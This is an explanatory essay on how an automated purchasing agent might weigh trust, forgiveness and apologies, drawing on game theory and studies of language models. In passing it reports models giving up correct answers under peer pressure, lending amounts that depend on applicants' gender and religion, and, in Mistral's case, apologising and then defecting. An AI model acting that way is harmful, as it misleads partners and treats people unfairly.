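| The same, stated with certainty | 19% | 48% | 58% |
| The same, with a short reason | 25% | 55% | 74% |

Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, which a model has good reason to abandon. But even when a model had kept a correct answer against one wrong peer, four wrong peers led it to abandon that answer in 15% of general-knowledge cases and 34% of hard-science cases.

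Giving way is not always a mistake. Suppose that a model and its four peers are each right 70% of the time, and each picks any particular wrong option 10% of the time. The model answers A and all four peers answer B. If the peers made their errors independently, the odds favour B over A by

(0.1 × 0.7⁴)/(0.7 × 0.1⁴) = 343 to 1.

If the four peers are copies that always make the same mistakes, they count as one peer and the odds are even. A model with no information about its peers can't tell whether they make the same mistakes. So a test in which the group is always wrong cannot distinguish gullibility from sensible deference.

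Hussain and Nielbo therefore also measured how often models accepted a correct answer from the group after getting a question wrong. They tried five kinds of instruction for resisting pressure, and every one that clearly made models keep more right answers also made them reject more corrections. On general-knowledge questions, the strongest published method raised the rate of keeping right answers by 7.9 points but lowered the rate of accepting corrections by 15.3. Only asking the model to reason before it answered improved both rates, by 7.2 and 9.6 points respectively. This happened only in subjects where models could work out the answer themselves. This makes sense because reasoning gives the model new evidence, which an instruction to stand firm does not.

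In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) gave each model's peers a history of agreeing or disagreeing with it, and the models responded to that history. One model kept 67.5% of its correct answers when peers with a record of disagreeing with it proposed a plausible wrong answer, but only 54% when the peers had always agreed with it. Overall, the models gave up more correct answers than they gained.

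That loss is partly a result of the design. The history shows how often a peer agreed with the model, not how often the peer was right. The peers' new answers also did not depend on that history, and on most questions only one of their three possible responses was correct, so listening to them was almost bound to do harm. The experiment shows that models use a record of agreement, but it doesn't test how well they would use a record of accuracy.

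Models also respond to labels that carry no evidence. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) had seven peers give 12 models the same wrong answer. Without labels, models adopted it 13.3% of the time. When the researchers assigned everyone to a "blue" or "green" group, models adopted it 16.4% of the time from peers of their own colour and 4.2% of the time from peers of the other colour. Models also followed AI peers more often than human ones. Adding a correct dissenter from another group raised conformity to the model's own group from 16.7% to 21.4% on average.

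Asking models to reason before answering removed most of these effects and halved conformity to unlabelled peers, to 6.7%. The remaining differences between colours were small. But a supplier can easily claim to belong to any group, so a dishonest one could use a false claim to influence an agent that answers without reasoning.

### Models judging people

The first experiments on models' trust in people, in 2024, mostly used the trust game to compare how much money models and people sent. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) still uses the game, but to estimate how much a model would return as trustee. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, argue that such games reveal little about trust in more realistic situations.

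Five models and 1,000 people read descriptions of a person with high or low ability, benevolence and integrity. They then rated a manager, lent money to a business owner, donated to a charity's founder, chose the length of a guided trip or decided how long to leave children with a babysitter. The table shows the correlation between their decisions and their ratings of each quality, for GPT-5 and for people. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

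| | Ability | Benevolence | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, GPT-5 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Manager, people | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Loan, GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Loan, people | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Babysitter, GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Babysitter, people | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Models and people both trusted able and honest candidates more in most situations. But people who thought someone competent also tended to think them kind and honest, while the models rated the three qualities more independently. Separate ratings are more useful to a purchasing agent that has to choose a precaution. However, the models may have learned this pattern from the research literature, where the three-part theory is common. Lerman and Dover added the four situations besides the manager one partly to reduce this problem.

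The models' decisions were also more predictable than people's, partly because repeated runs of one model vary less than hundreds of different people do. The models differed from one another too, so GPT-5's figures do not describe them all.

In the loan and donation tasks, the models' decisions also depended on the person's demographic group. Most models lent about $5,000 more to men than to women, and they added $2,000 to $14,000 for Jewish applicants. People showed weaker and less consistent biases, though a sample of 1,000 could miss small ones. The applicants were fictional, so nobody could check the models' estimates against repayment. But the descriptions gave no reason to think that men repay more reliably, so a lender using these models would trust some applicants too much or others too little.

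## Forgiving mistakes in repeated dealings

A reliable supplier sometimes fails through bad luck. A buyer that reacts too harshly loses a good partner, while one that overlooks every failure encourages cheating. Researchers have studied this trade-off mostly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for this game and had every program play every other. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won again in a second tournament, whose 63 entrants had all seen the results of the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates at once, it forgives as soon as the other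 player cooperates, and it is easy to predict.

### One error between two tit-for-tat players

In those tournaments, every move was carried out as programmed. Real dealings are noisy, and *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) defines the noise level as the probability that a player's chosen move is switched to its opposite. Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat, and in round 3 a server crash turns A's cooperation into a defection.

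| Round | A | B | What happens | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Normal play | 3, 3 |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | A's error | 5, 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | B copies A's error | 0, 5 |
| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | A copies B's retaliation | 5, 0 |
| 6 | Cooperates | Defects | B copies A again | 0, 5 |

The two now take turns punishing each other and average 2.5 a round instead of 3. Only another error can end this. If the player due to retaliate cooperates by mistake, both return to cooperation. If the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both keep defecting and get 1 a round. Over a long game all four combinations of moves become equally common, so each player averages 2.25, the same as if both had chosen their moves by tossing coins. This holds however rare errors are, but the average takes longer to settle at 2.25 when they are rarer.

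### Generosity, contrition and win-stay lose-shift

Generous tit-for-tat forgives some defections at random. It always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and it cooperates with probability q after a defection. The value of q must be low enough that nobody gains by defecting on purpose.

Consider a player who defects once and then goes back to cooperating. It gains 2 in the first round, by getting 5 instead of 3. In the next round its partner retaliates with probability 1 − q, and the player then gets 0 instead of 3. Defecting brings no gain if

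3(1 − q) ≥ 2, or q ≤ 1/3.

A player who defects in every round gets 5 with probability q and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4q. This is no better than 3 if q is at most 1/2. The first limit is stricter, so generous tit-for-tat can forgive at most one defection in three. EGTtools, a software library for evolutionary game theory, uses the general version of this calculation to set q. The limit is lower for impatient players. If the next round counts 0.9 times as much as this one, q can be at most 0.26.

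If players forgive each defection with probability q = 1/3, an error leads to two retaliations on average before one of them forgives. According to the philosopher Patrick Grim, when Nowak and Sigmund simulated evolution with random errors in 1992, generous tit-for-tat took over the population rather than plain tit-for-tat.

Contrite tit-for-tat is no more forgiving than plain tit-for-tat, but a player who has defected by mistake accepts one retaliation without hitting back. In the table, A would cooperate in round 5, ending the quarrel. As in the standing rules for indirect reciprocity, B's retaliation is justified, so A doesn't hold it against B. The rule only works if A knows that it made the error. If A cooperated and B misread the move, A sees B's retaliation as an unprovoked defection and retaliates, and the two alternate as before. The rule also can't repair an error made by a partner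 who plays plain tit-for-tat, because that partner would hit back when A retaliated.

Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after 1 or 0. After A's error, A gets 5 and defects again, while B gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1 and switch back to cooperating in round 5. But the rule takes advantage of a partner who always cooperates, because one accidental defection gets it 5 and it then keeps defecting. It is also easy to exploit, because it cooperates every other round against a permanent defector.

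| Strategy | Average payoff against a copy of itself, with 1% errors | What a permanent defector gets from it per round |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 2.97 | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.95 | 3 |

The last column ignores errors and the opening round. With these payoffs, an agent that always defects against win-stay lose-shift earns as much as one that cooperates, and slightly more if it is at all impatient.

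*A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) reported that win-stay, lose-shift did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations. Wu and Axelrod (1995), however, concluded in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that the rule is not robust. They found that generous tit-for-tat is highly effective among players who have not adapted to noise, and that contrite tit-for-tat is even more effective among players who have.

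### Later tournaments, and people

Tit-for-tat, which won Axelrod's original tournament, came fourteenth out of 50 in a rerun for the twentieth anniversary of his book. In another anniversary event, a team from Southampton University took the top three places through what was in effect a Sybil attack, entering 60 programs that recognised one another and colluded to raise the score of one of them.

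*Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) ran 50,000 tournaments in which 5% of moves went wrong. The best strategy was DBS, designed by Au and Nau. It models the other player's rule and treats a departure from that rule as an accident unless it persists. Another successful strategy plays tit-for-tat until the other player defects twice in a row, then defects forever.

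Forgiveness does not always win, though. In *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) ran 195 strategies through 45,686 tournaments. In those where fewer than half of all moves went wrong, the fourth-best strategy was Grudger, which never cooperates again after one defection, and a strategy that always defects came fifteenth. But these tournaments were very noisy. The researchers drew the noise level at random, so on average about a quarter of moves went wrong, and at that rate there may be little cooperation left to save. They also drew the opponents at random from a collection that includes many odd strategies, whereas a supplier chooses its behaviour with its buyers in mind.

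People adjust to noise without being told how. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. In the main treatments, the computer flipped one move in eight. Players knew when it had flipped their own move but not when it had flipped their partner's.

Where the payoffs could support cooperation, players in games with noise cooperated in 63–77% of the rounds immediately after a partner's first defection, against 13–42% in comparable games without noise. They also returned to cooperation somewhat more often after a breakdown, in 18–33% of cases against 6–28%. The most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before punishing. A player who knows that a partner ignores single defections can exploit this by defecting every other round, and average a payoff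 of 4. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the experiment, from 2016.

Patience was profitable in these treatments because cooperation was profitable. In the treatment where helping gave the partner only 1.5 times what it cost the helper, permanent defection was the most common strategy and earned the most.

### What one failure does to an estimate

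The purchasing agent doesn't copy its supplier's last move, but its estimate determines how forgiving it is. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, one failure takes the best possible estimate from 0.917 to 0.833, as noted earlier, and leaves 9 units of good evidence and 1 of bad. Each later delivery multiplies the weight of the failure by 0.9, so after k deliveries in a row

p = (11 − 0.9ᵏ)/12.

This reaches 0.90 when 0.9ᵏ falls to 0.2, which takes 16 deliveries. Without forgetting, a failure after 98 deliveries has little effect, but that effect takes longer to undo.

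| Record before the failure | Before | After | Deliveries in a row to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and perfect, forgetting factor 0.9 | 0.917 | 0.833 | 16, to reach 0.90 |
| 98 good, no forgetting | 0.990 | 0.980 | 99, to reach 0.990 |
| 7 good and 1 bad, no forgetting | 0.800 | 0.727 | 4, to reach 0.800 |

The forgetting factor therefore makes the agent lose and regain trust faster. ElSalamouny and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a factor of 0.5 leaves the estimate at about 0.5 after five successes followed by one failure, compared with 0.75 without forgetting.

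### Accident or betrayal

The right reaction depends on whether the failure was an accident or a betrayal. An accident is weak evidence about the next order, so the agent should keep buying. After a betrayal the agent should stop, because the supplier's conduct has changed and the old record is no longer a good guide to it.

An agent usually can't tell whether a failure was an honest mistake, but it can work out the odds. Suppose an honest supplier fails on 5% of orders and one that has turned dishonest fails on 80%. Before the failure, the agent thought there was a 1% chance that this supplier had turned dishonest.

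| | Chance that the supplier has turned | Chance that it delivers next time |
|---|---|---|
| After one failure | 14% | 0.85 |
| After two in a row | 72% | 0.41 |

The agent should overlook the first failure and leave after the second, much as the patient players did in the experiment. If it had started with a 10% suspicion, it should have left after the first. The agent can decide better if it finds out why the order failed. A crash that hit every customer on the same afternoon suggests an accident, while a failure on only the one unusually valuable order suggests it was deliberate.

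Even a buyer who is nearly sure that a failure was accidental may have reason to react a little. If suppliers learn that it accepts every excuse, some will start failing deliberately and claiming it was an accident. The one-in-three limit on generosity comes from the same problem.

### The distrust trap

The supplier stuck at 0.727 needs only a few good orders to recover, but the purchasing agent no longer places any with it. The agent finds out that it has overrated a supplier by placing orders, but it never finds out that it has underrated one because it doesn't order from that supplier.

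The damage can be large. Suppose a supplier really delivers nine orders in ten, each worth an average of 6 to the agent, and its record so far is 7–1. If the agent follows the reliance rule strictly and forgets nothing, there is a 26% chance that it will at some point drop this supplier for good, because a run of bad luck early on is enough. The organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot-stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on one again, even a cold one.

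Fudenberg and colleagues may have seen something similar. In every treatment, a substantial number of players seemed to defect permanently, even where this earned them little. The researchers concluded that these players had not fully learned how others played. Someone who always defects never sees how a partner would respond to steady cooperation, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

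Forgetting doesn't help an agent that has stopped dealing with a partner if old evidence fades only when new evidence arrives. If evidence fades with time instead, the agent's estimate moves back towards the base rate, which helps only if that rate is above the threshold. Other methods work better, but each has a drawback.

One option is a small trial order. At an estimate of 0.727, a full order has an expected cost of 0.91, while an order a tenth of the size has an expected cost of 0.09. If the agent counts a small order as a full outcome, two successful trials would raise the record to 9–2 and the estimate to 0.77. But a dishonest supplier can deliver small orders and cheat on large ones. If the agent guards against this by counting each trial as a tenth of an outcome, it needs 11 successful trials instead of two.

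Witness reports cost less if other buyers are still dealing with the supplier. The discounted report from the earlier example, worth 3.11 good outcomes and 0.44 bad ones, would raise the estimate from 0.727 to 0.76, enough for the agent to hire. But pooling information can also spread the trap. If all buyers share one record and follow the same rule, they all stop hiring at once and no new reports appear.

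The supplier can also offer a guarantee, such as a promise to pay 20 for a failure. That promise lowered the threshold to 0.5 in an earlier example, and here it would give the next order an expected value of 4.5. The order would also give the agent new evidence, but only about how the supplier behaves when failure costs it 20. Like a deposit, a guarantee requires someone to judge whether the supplier has failed, and it shuts out honest suppliers that can't afford it.

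Finally, the agent can occasionally rehire a supplier it dropped. Generous tit-for-tat similarly cooperates some of the time after a defection, so its forgiveness is also a way to collect information.

### How language models respond to a defection

Language models seemed unforgiving in early tests. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played ten rounds against a program that defected in the first and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. This may have been a way to score more points rather than a grudge, since defecting against a partner that keeps cooperating earns the most. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance exactly what the program would do, it defected throughout. When they told it instead that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in round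 3.

Adding one sentence reversed the result, so it is risky to treat such behaviour as a fixed trait. For this reason, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) includes a case study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that varies the persona, the wording of the instructions and the format of the memory.

A newer agent did forgive in a test from April 2026. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* used a game in which each of two agents chooses a quantity, and a high choice by one hurts the other. In round 6, the researchers made the opponent jump to 5.625, and the agent retaliated by raising its own choice to 5. When the opponent dropped to 2.5 in round 7, the agent went back to its cooperative 3.75. This is only one episode, and the opponent went below the cooperative level, to its own disadvantage, rather than just returning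 to it.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in ten-round games and counted how often each cooperated after its opponent's last move.

| Model | After cooperation | After a defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
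| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The figures don't support the sharp line Affonso draws between the Gemini 3 models, as grudge-holders, and most of the Claude models, as strict reciprocators. Tit-for-tat and a player who never forgives would both score 0% in the last column, because both defect straight after a defection. They differ in what they do once the opponent cooperates again. The figures also pool all opponents, including permanent defectors, against which refusing to cooperate is correct, and the frontier models played each combination of game and opponent only once. The table does suggest that none of the models that reliably return cooperation comes close to forgiving one defection in three.

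How much of the past a model sees also affects how often it cooperates. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the models could see. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the trust game, Gemma 3 12B cooperated 51.2% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 9.5% when it saw 80. When the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 rounds with invented records of cooperation, cooperation largely returned, so the content of the history mattered more than its length. A short memory works like a low forgetting factor because the model no longer sees old defections.

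The result was milder in the prisoner's dilemma itself. Five of the seven models cooperated in practically every round as long as they could see any history. Only GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell sharply, from 92.1% with two visible rounds to 20.6% with 80. Liu and colleagues didn't insert a defection into an otherwise cooperative game, so the experiment didn't test whether the models that always cooperated would forgive one.

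In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) had a small, 14-billion-parameter reasoning model play 30-round games against fixed strategies, showing it the last ten rounds. After each sentence of its reasoning, they measured which strategy it believed it was facing. Against tit-for-tat, its final belief was wrong in nearly half of all rounds, though in 94.6% of those cases it had been right earlier. As mutual defections piled up, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a permanent defector, so it kept defecting.

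The mistake is understandable, because after ten rounds of mutual defection a tit-for-tat player looks the same as a permanent defector. This is a worse version of the distrust trap, in which the model's own defections produce the evidence against its partner. Cooperating for two rounds would tell the two apart. With ten rounds left, this loses 2 points against a permanent defector, but against tit-for-tat it restores cooperation and gains 17. It is worth trying if the chance that the partner would respond is more than about 11%.

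## Apologies and compensation between agents

A supplier that has failed can ask the purchasing agent for another chance by apologizing, promising to do better or offering money. An apology is cheap talk, a message that the sender can send without giving anything up or committing to anything, so a supplier that means to cheat again can apologize as easily as an honest one.

### Why an apology has to cost something

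In the earlier example, after the supplier failed twice in a row, the agent put the chance that it had turned dishonest at 72% and the chance that it would deliver next time at 41%. If the supplier now apologises, how the agent should respond depends on how often honest and dishonest suppliers would each apologise.

| Honest suppliers apologise | Dishonest suppliers apologise | Chance of delivery after an apology |
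|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 90% of the time | 0.41 |
| 90% | 45% | 0.53 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.78 |

Only in the last row should the agent hire again. The argument that apologies must be costly has four steps.

1. The agent can't see whether the failures were accidents.
2. An apology therefore tells it something only if honest suppliers apologise more often than dishonest ones.
3. If apologies worked and cost nothing, both kinds would always apologise, and apologies would stop working.
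4. So an informative apology must cost more than it is worth to a supplier that will offend again, and less than it is worth to one that won't.

Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do sincere apologies need to be costly?*, turn the last step into a formula. Let e be the gain from cheating once, c the gain from one honest deal, and w the probability that the two parties deal again each time. They can then expect w/(1 − w) further deals. An apology that costs a separates the two kinds of supplier if

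e < a < cw/(1 − w).

Suppose, as before, that the supplier saves 20 by sending rubbish and earns 5 on an honest order. At w = 0.9, the future business is worth 45, so any apology that costs between 20 and 45 will work. If the apology costs 25, for example, a cheat won't pay that for the chance to gain another 20, but an honest supplier will pay it to keep business worth 45. At w = 0.8, the future business is worth only 20, so no apology can work.

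The model assumes that cheating always brings the same gain. But a supplier that could save 100 by cheating on the next order would pay 25 to keep trading with the agent, so the agent should compare the amount paid as an apology with what the supplier could gain next time.

The sacrifice involved in an apology doesn't have to be a payment. *Apologies as Signals* (Ho, 2012) treats apologies as signals about an agent's type. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) explains that apologies can separate good agents from bad ones in this model if good agents find apologising less burdensome, gain more from continuing the relationship, or fail in different situations.

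In one version, the customer accepts an apology but leaves for good if the failure happens again. Suppose losing the customer would cost either kind of supplier 45. Apologising is free at the time, but it exposes an honest supplier that fails on 5% of orders to an average loss of 2.25 on the next order. For a dishonest supplier that fails on 80%, the average loss is 36, which is 16 times as much.

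Ohtsubo and Watanabe doubt that such a threat would be credible, because a victim who forgives has just shown a reluctance to punish. This is a fair objection for people, but a purchasing agent could avoid it if the rule were fixed in its code and suppliers knew about the rule.

### Whether people notice the cost

Ohtsubo and Watanabe ran three experiments with Japanese students. In the first, 60 students imagined that a friend had kept their electronic dictionary for a week and then apologised, either with words alone or by also buying them lunch. In the second, 77 students read about apologies that inconvenienced the friend without benefiting the victim, such as cancelling a flight to apologise sooner. In the third, 42 students each learned that a partner had kept 800 of 1,000 yen, and all received the same handwritten message, "I am sorry but I had no choice." Half believed that the partner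 had paid the experimenters 500 yen to send it.

In all three experiments, students rated the costly apology as more sincere, by about one standard deviation. In the third, seven of the 21 students who received a free apology sent a complaint, compared with one of the 21 who received a costly one. The partner was fictitious and no student expected to deal with them again, so the experiments show that people notice whether an apology is costly, but not that they would rely on someone who made one.

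Other studies support parts of the model. *Checking Boxes for Making an Apology* cites a finding that people are more willing to make costly apologies to partners they value more, as the model requires. Ohtsubo, Watanabe and colleagues extended the work to seven countries in *Are costly apologies universally perceived as being sincere?*, and Halperin and colleagues cite the result as evidence that costly apologies can work better than less costly ones.

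In earlier work, costly apologies for accidents seemed more sincere than free ones but did not produce more forgiveness. Ohtsubo and Higuchi failed to replicate that pattern in *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*, although their title still describes the link with sincerity as the stronger one.

Words alone sometimes restore trust too. According to Schniter and Sheremeta (2014), people known to have broken trust often use promises and apologies effectively to regain it. Ohtsubo and Watanabe review three repeated-game experiments with differing results. In one, free apologies had little benefit. In another, they helped a little, but costly apologies helped more. In the third, apologies helped, but the benefit did not clearly increase with their cost.

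### Admitting incompetence or dishonesty

An apology also admits the failure, which can damage trust more than the expression of regret repairs it. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) describes a 2004 experiment by Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks in which participants acted as managers and watched a filmed interview with a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return in her previous job. They trusted her more if she apologised than if she denied the accusation when it concerned her competence, but the reverse was true when it concerned her integrity.

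Invented figures for suppliers show why the two cases might differ. Suppose nine in ten suppliers are competent, and competent ones botch 5% of orders while incompetent ones botch 30%. Suppose also that nine in ten are honest, and honest ones invent data in one order in 1,000 while dishonest ones do so in one in five. Finally, suppose a denial leaves the agent thinking the accusation has an even chance of being true.

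| Chance that the supplier is sound | Admits it | Denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Competent, if accused of botching an order | 60% | 75% |
| Honest, if accused of inventing data | 4% | 47% |

Even good suppliers make mistakes, so admitting one does little harm. A promise to do better could make up the 15 points, but could hardly make up 43.

Despite this finding, the purchasing agent should give little weight to a denial that requires nothing of the supplier, because a dishonest supplier has the most to gain from denying what it did. The participants also judged a hypothetical candidate and had nothing of their own at stake.

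### Promises and lies

Schweitzer and colleagues tested trust repair with real money. In each round, 262 participants could keep $6 or pass it to a partner, which tripled it to $18. The researchers had fixed the partner's moves in advance. The partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the remaining five. Before each of the first two rounds, the partner also falsely promised half the participants that it would return $12. Before round 3, the partner sent an apology, a promise always to return $9, both, or neither.

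The table shows, in percentage points, how much each message changed the share of participants who passed the money. The last column comes from a curve the researchers fitted to the data.

| | Round 3 | Round 6 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | +58 | +7 | 0 |
| Apology | +6 | +2 | +2 |
| Earlier lies, with no later message | 0 | −36 | −37 |
| Promise after earlier lies | +7 | +10 | +8 |

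The promise restored trust at once, but four rounds of good conduct without a promise restored it almost as well. The apology made no significant difference. It expressed regret but committed the partner to nothing, whereas the candidate's apology in the 2004 experiment included a promise not to repeat the offence. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest several other reasons for the weak result, including that their apology gave no explanation and offered nothing in return.

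The promise would matter more in a market than in the experiment. Participants saw what their partner would have returned even when they kept the money, so they could learn that it had reformed without taking a risk. A purchasing agent that has stopped ordering from a supplier cannot see whether the supplier has changed, but if a promise persuades it to place one more order, the supplier gets a chance to show that it has.

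Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers, but their data cover only five rounds of good conduct, too few to support that claim. The lies also raised the share of participants who passed money in round 2 by 35 percentage points, so more of the deceived participants lost money. Some of the lasting harm may come from those losses. Still, a buyer has good reason to give less weight to a promise from a supplier that has just broken two.

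### A coupon after a late ride

Halperin and colleagues ran a much larger test on the ride-hailing service Uber in 2017. It involved 1.5 million customers whose rides arrived much later than Uber had estimated, usually by at least 10 to 15 minutes. An hour later, Uber sent most of them an email with an apology, a $5 coupon or both, while a control group received nothing. In one version of the apology, Uber promised to work on better estimates. Three of the four researchers had worked for Uber.

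The table shows how much more or less customers spent than the control group, after subtracting the value of any coupons.

| | First 7 days | First 84 days |
|---|---|---|
| Coupon alone | +1.5% | +0.8% |
| Basic apology | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Basic apology and coupon | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| Apology with a promise | −0.2% | −1.4% |
| Apology with a promise, and coupon | +0.8% | −0.6% |

Only the two increases of 1.5% were statistically significant at the 5% level. When the researchers pooled all apologies without a coupon, the effect was significantly negative by day 84. Among customers who had three late rides, those who received a third apology with a coupon spent less than those who received only two apologies. Halperin and colleagues attribute this to an apology working as a promise, which the next late ride breaks.

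The effects were small compared with the damage, since Halperin and colleagues estimate that a very late ride reduces a customer's later spending by 5–10%. The test also put verbal apologies at a disadvantage, because customers opened only about 30% of the emails. But a separate study at Via, another ride-hailing company, also found that an apology without compensation had no significant effect and that a $5 coupon after a bad ride raised spending.

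A coupon can bring customers back without restoring their trust. If the supplier takes 5 off the purchasing agent's next order, the possible gain rises to 15 and the possible loss falls to 25, so the threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.625. An agent with an estimate of 0.7 would hire again, although it trusts the supplier no more than before. Halperin and colleagues argue that their coupon did more than cut the price, because a $5 coupon sent at a random time did worse. However, customers could use the randomly timed coupon several times within a week, which makes the comparison unreliable.

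In an experiment by Abeler and colleagues on an auction website, a seller tried to get unhappy buyers to change their bad ratings. Apologies persuaded more of them than offers of money did. Halperin and colleagues suggest that a buyer loses little by changing a rating, and that offering money for it may have looked like a bribe. People may forgive without compensation when they lose nothing by it, but want more than an apology before they take another risk.

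### When an apology becomes a licence to cheat

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, compensation can settle an accidental defection without retaliation. Suppose a player who defects against a cooperator pays the victim an amount a, and the victim keeps cooperating. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who deliberately defects in every round and always pays gets 5 − a per round. Steady cooperation gets 3, so a must be at least 2 to remove the gain from deliberate defection.

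| Compensation | Habitual defector gets | Victim gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

If the payment is 1.5, a player can profit by cheating and then paying it. The victim may keep accepting the payment, because 1.5 is better than the 1 that each player would get from mutual defection. If the payment is 3, the victim loses nothing and cheating is no longer profitable. Two players who follow this rule and make errors 1% of the time average 2.99 per round, compared with 2.98 for contrite tit-for-tat.

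Compensation can also be too large. If the victim would otherwise defect forever, and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, a player who defected by accident would lose 18 in future payoffs. It should offer up to that amount to restore cooperation, but no more. The victim also has to be ready to retaliate, or nobody would have a reason to compensate it.

This simple calculation leaves out how strategies spread through a population. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) cites evolutionary models that include this spread. In these models, apology and forgiveness help repair agreements after failures.

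### Four language models say sorry

Most research on apologies by AI systems is about how people receive them. In experiments published in November 2026, Ufeoshi and colleagues studied what the systems do after apologizing. They had four models (Mistral Large 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) play a prisoner's dilemma with penalties. In the standard version, each player loses 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and its partner loses 10. Two other versions raised the penalty for mutual defection, and one of them also raised the penalty for mutual cooperation to 5.

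The researchers told two agents, both copies of the same model, what had supposedly happened in the first round instead of letting them play it. Each agent decided whether to apologise, in at most 30 words, and gave a reason. The agents then saw each other's messages and chose whether to cooperate in the next and final round. The 8,640 records consist of 480 games like this, 7,680 in which the agents also read about an earlier round and who had apologised in it, and 480 in which they could offer compensation.

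GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely otherwise. Claude was less consistent, and in games without an earlier round it sometimes apologised even after both sides had cooperated. After exploiting its partner, Claude apologised about 70% of the time if both had apologised in the earlier round, but only 23% of the time if it alone had apologised. Mistral apologised almost every time its partner had exploited it.

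The next table shows how often each side cooperated after a free apology by a model that had defected.

| | Exploited its partner: apologiser | Exploited its partner: partner | Both had defected: apologiser | Both had defected: partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

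Claude's apologies predicted cooperation. After exploiting its partner, it cooperated 73% of the time if it apologised and 41% if it didn't. Mistral's apologies could predict defection. After mutual defection, it cooperated 49% of the time when it apologised and 94% when it didn't. When Mistral's partner had exploited it and the agents knew of no earlier round, both agents apologised and then defected in all 30 games.

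GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated after apologising, but their partners often did not. More than half of Gemini's victims defected in the next round. This may not mean that the apology failed, because a victim playing contrite tit-for-tat would also retaliate once before cooperating again. The games stopped too early to show whether Gemini's victims would have returned to cooperation.

The models' stated reasons did not reliably predict their behaviour. When models that had exploited a partner gave "repair trust" as their reason, both sides then cooperated in about 74% of Claude's games and 23% of Mistral's. Some mismatches may have come from confusion, since Claude sometimes proposed that both sides "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defection. A broken promise in these records therefore does not prove that the model lied.

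### Paying compensation

In the last 480 games, an agent that apologised could take over some of its partner's penalty. Models did this only after defecting. The results after a model had exploited its partner, with 30 games each, were:

| | Games with compensation | Average payment | Payer then cooperated | Partner then cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 14 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% | 21% |
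| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral | 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% | 3% |

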